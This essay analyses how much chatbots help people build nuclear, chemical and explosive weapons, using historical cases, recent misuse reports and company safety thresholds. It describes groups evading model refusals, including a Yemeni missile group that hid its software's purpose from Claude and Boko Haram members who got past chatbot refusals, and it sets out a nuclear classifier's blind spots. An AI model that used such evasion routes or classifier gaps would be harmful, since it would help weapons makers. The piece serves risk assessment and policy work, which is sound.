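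The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three, in part because the physicists chose the harder of the two wartime approaches. They chose it partly because they found it a more appealing problem. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, pointed out that a real government might prefer quick results. Dobson recalled that after the final briefing at Livermore, the veteran weapons designer James Frank told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly comparable to Hiroshima.

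The public can't check this, because the government still withholds the design and most of the conclusions. The Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubted the physicists' confidence and cites a critique by Eby and Germain. When an audience asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they couldn't, because these three were in the top quartile of Americans with physics doctorates. The three also had use of a weapons laboratory's computers, but no access to its secrets.

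A chatbot might still provide some uplift by letting three average physicists do what these three did, or by helping the same three finish sooner. But the original three produced only a document, like the participants in the planning trials. In *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), Wellerstein writes that designing a bomb on paper is "nothing doing" compared with producing the material and assembling the device without dying.

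The experiment's cost estimates support him. The main expense would be plutonium production, estimated at about $60 million to build the plants and $10 million a year to run them, in the dollars of the time. The plants would need several hundred employees, while the design took about three person-years, not counting support staff. If "several hundred" means 300, running the plants for a year would take a hundred times as much labour as the whole design.

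Frank was also sceptical that documents could transfer the necessary skill. He told officials that many people after the war had believed in a secret that could pass to another country "on a few pieces of paper". He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to pass on. The National Security Archive connects his point to tacit knowledge. The experiment can't show how much of a barrier the lack of that knowledge would have been, because nobody tried to make the parts.

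### Secret from the moment of creation

The physicists needed security clearances even though they had used only public sources. US law treats most information about designing nuclear weapons as "restricted data" no matter who produces it, so their own ideas were what lawyers call "born classified", meaning secret as soon as they had them.

When Energy Department reviewers declassified parts of the experiment's records, they removed the list of public works the physicists had consulted. Hiding that list makes sense only if choosing the right sources is a useful part of designing a weapon. The removal therefore supports GAO's view that assembling public facts can matter, against critics who see no danger in anything already available. However, it is evidence only of what cautious officials believe, and the National Security Archive thinks the reviewers probably withheld too much elsewhere.

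The doctrine faced a public test in 1979, when a small magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to print an article about how a hydrogen bomb works by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who campaigned against nuclear weapons. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) temporarily barred the magazine on March 9 from publishing any restricted data in the article, and he later granted a preliminary injunction.

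Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* how unusual the government's theory was. Under this theory, the government didn't have to show that anyone had leaked the information or that an official had ever classified it, only that the information met the legal definition and the publisher had the state of mind the law required. The government argued that the article would speed the spread of nuclear weapons by helping countries that wanted a hydrogen bomb, according to a contemporary news report, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (Papers Past).

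The magazine replied that the information was already public. Its own account of the case, Opinion Archives' *Wrestling with Leviathan*, counts more than 25 publications and broadcasts that had stated at least one of the three concepts the government wanted to protect. Then a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed an article containing restricted data about hydrogen bombs. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts. The courts therefore never finally decided whether the doctrine could justify blocking publication.

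No private individual built a hydrogen bomb after the articles appeared, but this is weak evidence that publication was harmless. Christianson writes in *U.S. v. The Progressive* that neither Morland's article nor the others gave much more than a general description, and they lacked the many technical details needed to design a weapon. The Nth Country physicists had seen no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test explosion, which rules out private individuals whatever the articles contained. The government was mainly worried about other countries, and we can't tell from the public record whether any of them learned something useful.

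### A truck driver's reconstruction

John Coster-Mullen, a truck driver from Wisconsin with no college degree, went much further than Morland. He spent more than 25 years working out how the two wartime bombs were built. He interviewed scientists, engineers and mechanics from the Manhattan Project, requested government documents and did his own calculations, according to the Nuclear Museum. In 2004 he completed a full-scale replica of the Hiroshima bomb, which went on display in a Utah museum.

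He had no formal training and published the results himself. A 2008 New Yorker profile, excerpted by the History News Network, called his account of the bombs' inner workings the most accurate available, ahead of those by dozens of historians. That is a magazine writer's judgment, and anyone able to check the details against official drawings would probably not be allowed to confirm them.

Coster-Mullen slowly pieced together scattered facts, as people now ask chatbots to do. But he also collected facts that existed only in old engineers' memories, which a model couldn't learn until somebody wrote them down. Now that he has, a model may have learned parts of his work from the internet. According to one unconfirmed claim, a chatbot produced schematics of a wartime bomb. If it did, his book is the obvious comparison.

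He told The New Yorker that the secret of the atomic bomb is "how easy they are to make". His career suggests otherwise, since he may have known as much about those two bombs as any private citizen and still had only a replica. MPR News' *North Korea designed a nuke. So did this truck driver* (2017) sets his work beside North Korea's test that year of a weapon at least ten times as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb. North Korea had a state's money, staff and plants for making fissile material, which mattered more than any difference in the quality of their drawings.

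In an interview with Thomas (2026) in *Q&A*, Wellerstein objects to treating knowledge as something a person either has or lacks. People often understand some things about a subject while misunderstanding others. Someone may know exactly where a part goes without knowing how to make it or recognise a bad one. A chatbot's correct description of a bomb could leave its user in the same position.

### Fissile material as the main barrier

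Making the enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb takes large industrial plants and specialised staff. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a report by leading US scientific bodies, concludes that only governments can build and run such plants. It calls acquiring enough enriched uranium the hardest step in making a crude bomb. Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard, told Canadian legislators that more than 90% of the Manhattan Project's work and money went into producing the nuclear material (openparliament.ca).

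If everything else was 10% of the effort, design help could save at most a tenth of the total, even if a perfect adviser did all of that work. The proportion could differ for a new programme, because the wartime project was rushed and tried several ways of making the material at once.

Theft is the alternative, and governments guard and monitor the material to prevent it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, recorded 4,626 incidents of nuclear or other radioactive material outside official control from 1993 to 2025. Only 359 were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material involved tiny amounts, and that the few larger seizures all took place in or before 1994. Most traffickers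 were opportunists with few resources and little technical skill.

These figures are only partly reassuring because they mostly describe smugglers who got caught, and the IAEA does not know how many sales succeeded. The barrier also depends on continued effort to guard nuclear material. The National Academies note that civilian stocks of separated plutonium are growing, and cite an index showing that security has worsened since 2020 in the countries with the most material to protect.

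The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and nuclear ambitions, but could achieve little with them because it lacked fissile material. Its "construction minister", Kiyohide Hayakawa, visited Russia 21 times between 1992 and 1995. US Senate investigators found the question "how much is a nuclear warhead?" and several prices in his papers, but couldn't tell whether he had discussed a purchase with anyone. The cult also had a follower on the staff of Russia's leading nuclear research institute.

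In 1993 the cult bought a remote Australian sheep farm with a known uranium deposit for about $400,000, and its members talked of shipping the ore abroad. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) describes both efforts, neither of which produced a bomb. Even if the cult had mined the uranium successfully, it would still have needed an enrichment plant. A chatbot could have quickly explained that need, but the explanation would not have made the plant any easier to build.

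### When engineering help could matter

Bunn said that repeated government studies in several countries had found it plausible that terrorists with stolen material could make a crude, unsafe bomb. They would need to be well organised and able to sustain a long project, with some knowledge of physics, considerable knowledge of explosives and some ability to machine the material. Selden, looking back on his own experiment, thought it possible for a "really technically savvy" group with plenty of resources.

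A chatbot could plausibly help with much of the knowledge on Bunn's list but might do little for the rest. The National Academies also think that the scientific expertise for a crude device "may be within the reach" of a group that obtained enriched uranium. If so, a model would add most for a group that would fall just short without it, since a stronger group might not need the help and a very weak one would fail even with it.

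The effect of design advice also depends on timing. In a hypothetical example, a state needs six years to build and run its plants and three years to design a bomb, and does both at once. Advice that cuts the design time to one year would not give the state a bomb any sooner, because it would still have to wait for the material. A group that had already stolen the material would be ready two years sooner, leaving the police much less time to find it.

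A state might also use a model to solve engineering problems in the plants themselves, the slowest part of the project and the kind of work that Groves kept out of the Smyth Report. Or it might combine a model's advice with stolen material, which could cut years off a hostile state's path to its first bomb, according to *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11* in Issues in Science and Technology. The design could then become what holds up the project. States with trained engineers have built nuclear weapons in the past eighty years, so the fact that no private group has done so is little comfort about either possibility.

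### Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons

Aum got much further with chemistry. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, recruited scientists from Japan's top universities and paid for their work with followers' donations and profits from yoga classes and health food businesses, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. They made sarin and VX, nerve agents that governments had already developed, so they didn't need to invent a new weapon.

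On June 27, 1994, members released sarin in Matsumoto, targeting judges in a court case involving the cult. The judges survived, but eight other people died. On March 20, 1995, five members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The attack killed 13 people, and a 14th victim died in 2020. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* puts the number of injured at more than 5,800, based on compensation payments.

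Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) interviewed imprisoned members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo*, the best-known account of its weapons programme. They found that the programme had many accidents and failures. The cult could buy the equipment and materials it needed on the open market, but it never found a way to spread its chemical or biological agents precisely. The deaths in Matsumoto, for example, followed a change in the wind.

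The group's organisation made things worse. Its leaders did most of the important work themselves to keep it secret, which cut them off from people with useful skills. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that they also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and erratic leadership for many of the engineering problems.

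Still, Danzig and colleagues concluded that the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested, while the biological one failed. Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, attributed the difference partly to tacit knowledge. Biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", he said, but with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". That training is a major requirement, as Anthropic's chemical tests of Mythos 5 also suggested.

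The attacks led several prominent people to predict a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years later, *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited those predictions, none of which had come true. High technical barriers could explain this, but so could a shortage of groups that wanted to carry out such an attack. Better advice from chatbots would change little if few groups had that aim, but it could change a lot if many wanted chemical weapons and couldn't make them.

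### What a patient adviser might have changed

A chatbot would have been most useful to Aum as an expert the cult didn't have to recruit. Each specialist it brought in added skill but was another person who might talk. Its lead biologist was a virologist trying to work with bacteria. A model could have answered questions outside his field without the cult recruiting anyone else, although the developer of a commercial model would have had a record of the conversations.

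A chatbot would have helped less with the cult's bad judgment. Its advice would have depended on what its users reported, and these users exaggerated their results. The leader overruled his own scientists and could have ignored a chatbot too. A chatbot also could not have stopped the police, whose actions disrupted the work several times even though the investigation was, in the report's words, "remarkably lax".

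Danzig compared groups like Aum that keep trying to someone playing Russian roulette, who gets several empty chambers and then a loaded one. Taken literally, with a fresh spin each time, the comparison gives each attempt a one-in-six chance of working. The table shows what happens if advice doubles that chance. The numbers are only an illustration.

| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success without advice | With advice | Ratio |
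|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 42% | 70% | 1.7 |
| 6 | 67% | 91% | 1.4 |

A group that can keep trying will probably succeed eventually even without advice. Advice therefore makes a bigger proportional difference to people who will get only one or two attempts before the police or an accident stops them. People also learn from failure, so one attempt affects the odds of the next. A good adviser could speed up that learning, but a confidently wrong one could waste several attempts.

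Aum's case shows that working chemistry is only part of a working weapon. The cult was disorganised and had poor delivery methods, but it still killed more than 20 people with sarin. Because it already had trained scientists, its case can't show how much an adviser would help people without training.

### How the barriers differ

Fox News' *Study* quotes a rule of thumb from Danzig and colleagues that conventional bomb makers need days, chemists need weeks and nuclear terrorists need years. The estimates are very rough, and Aum's chemists took much longer than a few weeks, but the ranking fits the historical record.

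| Weapon | Rule-of-thumb time | What limits people most |
|---|---|---|
| Simple explosives | Days | Neither materials nor skill as much as for the other two |
| Chemical weapons | Weeks | Skill, production and delivery |
| Nuclear weapons | Years | Fissile material |

Advice can do little for someone who wants a nuclear weapon but lacks the material. With simple explosives, correct instructions are much closer to all that a person needs, as the BBC's working device suggests. But people have long made them without chatbots, which limits how much a chatbot can improve their chances. Someone who already has a 50% chance of success can at most double it.

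Advice may be able to make the most difference with chemical weapons. Their ingredients are easier to get than fissile material, and many more people lack the skill to use them than lack the skill to make a simple bomb. How much a chatbot can help depends on how far written advice can replace laboratory training, which Aum's scientists already had.

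## Known attempts to use chatbots for weapons

People have used chatbots in real attacks and weapons programmes, and the known cases mostly involve explosives, rockets and drones. The evidence comes from company reports, police statements, court papers and interviews with former fighters. These cases have no comparison group, so the best clue to whether a chatbot made a difference is what other knowledge and resources the person had.

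### Missile software in Yemen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat intelligence report, describes a group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Anthropic does not say who the group worked for.

The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude wrote software for steering and stabilising a rocket, and helped run a flight simulation. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but some got through, partly because the group hid what the software was for.

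Anthropic says it has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but that the group test-fired a guided rocket and the test "appears to have failed". It infers the failure because the group returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. ABC News summarised this less carefully, as an unsuccessful attempt to build missiles.

That is a reasonable inference, since the group asked why the launch had failed. But it covers only one launch. The fault could have been in the engine or the airframe rather than in anything Claude wrote, and Anthropic does not say what Claude told the group about it. Early rocket tests often fail, and a group that can start diagnosing a failure the same day may do better next time. Anthropic mentions no launch of the two larger missiles.

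Claude probably saved the group a lot of work, but it's less clear whether the group could have done that work without Claude. Anthropic says the people in its weapons development cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it, so they were much more like Aum's chemists than like the novices in the laboratory trial. To estimate the uplift, someone would need to know how good the group's software was before Claude and whether the group could have hired programmers. Anthropic has the conversations and could ask a guidance engineer how long the same work would normally take, but it says its view of the overall programme was limited.

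Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, so they can still use it.

The report includes five other weapons cases, three in China and two in Russia. In one, a team that Anthropic thinks were Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones meant to pick targets and detonate without a human decision. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. In another, a user in China had Claude write much of a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. A state weapons programme produces a great deal of paperwork, so writing it faster could shorten the schedule.

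Chatbots have recently become better at improving the software of a drone or missile. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that a year earlier "the models just wouldn't be as good at that task".

### Boko Haram's AI units

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, learned about chatbot use by interviewing 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, from both of its rival factions, in 57 face-to-face sessions. Her study, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, came out on July 10, 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

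The former members said they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they asked for help designing explosive devices, identifying captured equipment, repairing weapons and planning attacks. The chatbots sometimes refused, but trained members could get around this. One man said the group's bombs had become more powerful after it used AI advice on what to put in them. Another said the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

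Both factions set up AI units, which ASIS International puts at five to 20 people each. Foreign trainers, some of them linked to Islamic State, brought laptops and taught selected commanders how to use the chatbots. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session.

The group assigns people to use chatbots and pays for subscriptions, so it must think they're useful. But Juelich does not measure how much the chatbots improved the group's abilities, or claim that they enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Boko Haram had been setting off bombs for more than a decade before ChatGPT existed. The trainers came through the same networks that had long passed on weapons skills, so they may have brought other expertise along with the laptops. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* also mentions the internet and foreign and homegrown expertise as sources of the jihadists'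 know-how.

Most ordinary fighters weren't allowed to use the chatbots, so they sent questions to commanders or the AI unit and got answers back. A fighter who credits AI with a bigger explosion may therefore be repeating what a commander told him. The public accounts of the study include no chat records against which to check such claims.

Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." If he is right, chatbots helped partly by keeping bomb makers alive to try again. But Juelich could interview only survivors, so her sample would exclude anyone who died following a chatbot's wrong answer, which could make the advice look more accurate than it was.

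The age of the evidence is also unclear. The Washington Examiner dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, while Small Wars Journal (2026) dates them mostly to 2023 and 2024. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. If so, they mostly used models that are now several generations old. Newer models may refuse more reliably, but they would also give better answers to anyone who got past the refusals.

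Some of the former Boko Haram members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, although the group's use of AI remained conventional. One likely reason is that such weapons are difficult to produce. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests another, arguing that groups with close local ties avoid catastrophic violence because they depend on surrounding communities for recruits and resources. Boko Haram has killed many local people, so this dependence can't do much to restrain its ordinary attacks, though it might still discourage a chemical one.

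### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, shot himself and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people suffered minor injuries, and the hotel had almost no damage. The Associated Press's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025) reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) reports that he also asked how to acquire and use explosive materials, and that experts disagreed over whether ChatGPT's role was a cause for concern.

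In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. The company had an interest in saying so, but the claim is easy to believe for questions about ammunition and fireworks law. A search engine would probably have served him nearly as well. The limited damage also suggests that he didn't learn to make a very powerful bomb, although he called the explosion a stunt and may not have wanted one.

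On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself, injuring others and destroying the building. In January he had used an AI chat application to research how to make powerful explosions, according to the affidavit summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. The department did not name the application or describe its answers.

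Bartkus also allegedly had a human partner, Daniel Park. Prosecutors charged Park with sending him about 180 pounds of an explosive ingredient shortly before a visit, and with paying for another 90 pounds days before the attack. The visit began three days after the chatbot research and lasted two weeks, during which the two men ran experiments in a garage. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that Park had been buying the ingredient since 2022 and had written recipes.

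If these allegations are true, the chatbot was probably not essential. Even without it, Bartkus had Park, who had recipes, materials and time to experiment with him, and the plan seems to have been under way when he asked the chatbot. The chatbot may still have helped him understand or check what Park knew. But without Park, he would have needed another source for a large amount of material, which a chatbot could not supply.

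Bartkus and his helper met in fringe online forums. This partly supports Jonathan Hall's concern that terrorists no longer have to win a stranger's trust in person, but the internet did not replace the human helper in this case.

### The closest nuclear and chemical cases

No confirmed case of someone using a chatbot to work on a nuclear or chemical weapon is widely known. Less prominent cases could exist in court records, or in evidence that governments and companies have not made public.

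Anthropic's report has sections on biological misuse and conventional weapons, but none on nuclear or chemical weapons. Its cases closest to chemical weapons involve toxins, poisons made by living things, which the chemical and biological weapons treaties both cover. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms and a program for optimising toxins, saying the aim was to find painkillers and other drugs. Another redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme and told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports.

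Anthropic doesn't assert that these scientists meant harm. Its biology classifier let most of the work through by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and a program that designs toxins can also serve medicine. The vague progress reports are suspicious, but a scientist might also want to hide promising work from competitors. Both cases show that a model can help with research relevant to toxin weapons, but not that anyone was building one.

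Two reports from November 2026 are weaker evidence still. *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (PowerTalk 1460, 2026) reports that a man in Charlotte sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him. Even if he proves it, a plot to poison one person is not what people usually mean by a chemical weapon. *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (Talker News, 2026) reports that police evacuated 80 properties when they raided the home of a "doomsday prepper". Its keywords include "ChatGPT" and "nuclear weapon", but also "gunpowder" and "improvised explosive device". These keywords are not evidence that he tried to build a nuclear weapon or that a chatbot helped him.

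### Why misuse reports are incomplete

Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, but not what they do elsewhere. In one of its biology cases, a service for researchers sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. In a weapons case, a user in China used Claude alongside another model that ran on an internal network, where nobody outside could easily have seen what that model was asked. Open-weight models create the same problem for every developer. According to WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026), Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism singles out copies with their refusals removed as a gap that terrorists could exploit.

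This also makes it risky to compare companies by how much misuse they report. A company that looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds will seem to have more dangerous users than one that never looks.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse", so they can't show how common such use is. It does report finding about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company withheld the names, countries and biological agents in its biology cases, which protects people who may have done nothing wrong but also keeps outsiders from checking Anthropic's judgment.

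Public records are biased in a different way, because they will show more chatbot use as chatbots become ordinary tools, even if that use makes no difference to attacks. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker contains more than 30 public cases of terrorists and violent extremists using AI, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime prevention organisation. Many such cases become public because police search an attacker's devices. If 40% of adults used chatbots and attackers were no different, about 40% of attackers would have used one. Some of that use is unrelated to making a weapon. For example, a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates in Finland in 2025 had used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto, according to DW.

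The lack of confirmed chemical cases is weak evidence that chatbots don't help. Suppose that without chatbots there would be one serious attempt to make a chemical weapon every ten years on average, that chatbots doubled this rate, and that half of all attempts became public. The chance of hearing of no attempts in the four years since ChatGPT's release would then be about 67%. Without the doubling, it would be only somewhat higher, at about 82%.

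## How companies and laws draw the line

Four years of public cases can't show how often a chatbot will help someone make a chemical weapon. Before AI companies release their models, they still have to decide what the models may do, and legislators have to decide what to require of the companies. Both have set written thresholds, which differ most on nuclear weapons.

### Four companies' thresholds

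A company threshold describes an ability that triggers a promise of stronger safeguards if a model has it or the company can't rule it out. The table compares the lowest threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models. The last row comes from xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) and the company's model cards.

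| Company | Who gets help | How much help | Which weapons | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help creating a known threat | Biological and chemical | The tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | "Significant" help making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Chemical and biological | Not stated |
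| Google | Anyone with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | All CBRN | A world without generative AI |
| xAI | "Bad actors" | A lower barrier to entry, judged largely by test scores | All CBRN | Human experts, on some tests |

The most important terms, "meaningful", "significant" and "severe", have no numerical definitions. One critic points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with the right background, that would range from a hundred new weapon makers to a million. In practice, a company's staff decide case by case, guided by test results and outside experts.

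OpenAI and Anthropic also have a higher threshold, for new weapons. Anthropic would consider it crossed if a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. For this threshold Anthropic does give a baseline, the best AI models of 2023, so help that GPT-4 could already provide doesn't count, although it would count against OpenAI's 2021 baseline. Anthropic also limits this threshold to weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19. Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so although the threshold nominally covers both chemical and biological weapons, in practice it applies mostly to biological ones.

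Google uses two baselines. It judges how dangerous a model is against a world without generative AI. When it decides whether to release the model, it may also consider what rival models already offer, reasoning that a release adds little risk if an equally capable rival has weaker safeguards. A model can therefore cross the threshold and still be released. This is sensible for a single release, but it lets the least careful company set the safety standard for every company that reasons the same way.

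METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names xAI as one of two companies whose policies rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Outsiders can check a numerical threshold more easily than a term like "meaningful", but its value depends on the quality of the test. In its August 2025 model card for Grok 4, xAI reported that the model answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests, and no more than about 1% when testers added jailbreaks. Another AI model graded the responses. Five months later, LBC's reporters got weapons instructions from Grok in less than five minutes.

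OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document it published for regulators, gives examples of what falls below its threshold. The lowest tier includes collecting public information "within distinct domains" and even giving step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. To reach the next tier, a model must offer something like a conversation with an expert, including successful troubleshooting and information that a non-specialist would struggle to find.

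By that standard, a chemical version of GAO's plans might not cross the line, because GAO said the information wasn't new. But a complete attack plan combines several subjects, so the answer depends on how OpenAI interprets "distinct domains".

### Who tracks nuclear weapons

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had a tracked category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The current version still tracks biological and chemical threats but moves nuclear and radiological ones to a list of "research categories", which have no thresholds. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can measure it. In a document for regulators, OpenAI writes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development "outside of a classified context", and that fissile material and specialised equipment are serious physical barriers.

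Anthropic made a similar change. In 2025 its main weapons threshold covered help with any CBRN weapon, and that March it added another for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Neither appears in the version of its main policy in force since July 2026, which has no public nuclear threshold. The company still covers nuclear and radiological threats in a separate compliance framework written for a California law, and it runs a nuclear classifier.

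Dropping the threshold for state programmes is harder to defend than dropping the one for novices, because a state with its own plants has more to gain from engineering help. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates the work of top research teams, and it mentions weapons development as one field where such automation could matter. But it currently evaluates only automated AI research.

Google includes nuclear weapons at both of its CBRN levels. It added the lower level in April 2026 to cover attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) describe it, in an updated note to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also tracks all four kinds of weapon. However, a company can list nuclear weapons without testing for them, and OpenAI's point about classification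 applies to every company.

xAI has changed its wording more clearly than its tests. It did not evaluate Grok 4's nuclear capabilities in August 2025. xAI explained that governments restrict the relevant information, which makes models less likely to learn it, and that they also monitor nuclear materials closely. The company added that Grok's standing instructions to refuse weapons requests covered nuclear weapons too.

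That November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) listed nuclear weapons among the subjects of its capability tests. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a CBRN section, and the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated June 30, lists nuclear threats among the risks of misuse. But in the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* from SpaceXAI, the name xAI now trades under, the corresponding section is titled "Biological and chemical capabilities and safeguards", and its first test is about virology. It is unclear whether the company has ever published results from testing its models on nuclear weapons.

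### A classifier built with the government

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has the knowledge to judge a chatbot's answers about nuclear weapons but can't share much of it. Anthropic, which has the model, can't freely share its users' conversations. They found a way to work together that avoided both problems.

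NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, wrote hundreds of artificial prompts to test it, and sent its labels to the NNSA, which checked them. The two sides repeated this cycle several times. Nobody had to reveal a weapon design or a real user's messages.

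The NNSA meant to share its list of warning signs, so it had to leave off any question that is suspicious only because of something secret. The classifier is therefore likely to be better at catching people whose questions are obviously about weapons than at catching an expert with a narrow technical question.

Anthropic announced the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) drew attention to the other 5.2% of harmful prompts, which the classifier labelled benign.

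These figures also reveal roughly how many harmless prompts there were. If the only mistakes were missed harmful prompts, then:

share of prompts that were harmful = (1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* gives the total as more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 harmless. Zero false alarms on 81 harmless prompts is a good result, but a classifier with an actual false-alarm rate of 3.6% would get the same result about one time in twenty. Axios also reports that Anthropic used the prompts for both training and testing. If Anthropic tuned the classifier on the same prompts it tested, the real rate on similar prompts could be higher than the test implies.

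Small differences in the false-alarm rate matter a lot because hardly anyone who asks about nuclear weapons wants to build one. The table assumes a million conversations about nuclear topics, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier that catches 95 of the harmful ones. The figures of a million and 100 are invented.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|
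| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.6% | 36,000 | 0.3% |

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately suspicious, and Anthropic has not published a detection or false-alarm rate for real conversations.

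### Is there anything to guard?

Heidy Khlaaf objects, in the AI Now Institute's summary, that a model that was never trained on nuclear secrets has none to reveal. xAI gave nearly the same argument for not testing Grok 4. Khlaaf is probably right that public training data contains few real secrets, and she is right that there is no public evidence that the classifier has ever stopped one from getting out. The NNSA has not made public the findings from its year of testing.

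But a model can be useful without secrets if it puts public facts together well. The government seems to believe this, since it removed the Nth Country physicists' reading list from the records it released. By December 2025 xAI was warning that models without safeguards could "automate knowledge compilation" and so help people past bottlenecks in weapons development. The warning included nuclear weapons, although in August xAI had not expected models to help much with those. Khlaaf can still reply that the main bottleneck for a nuclear weapon is material, which a model can't produce by compiling knowledge.

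The classifier can also help identify people who may be trying to build a weapon, a use her argument doesn't cover. Someone who spends weeks asking how to get fissile material is worth noticing even if every answer is worthless, so the classifier can be useful for this without protecting any secret information. How well it works depends on how often it raises false alarms, which is why the missing figure for real traffic matters.

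### California and the European Union

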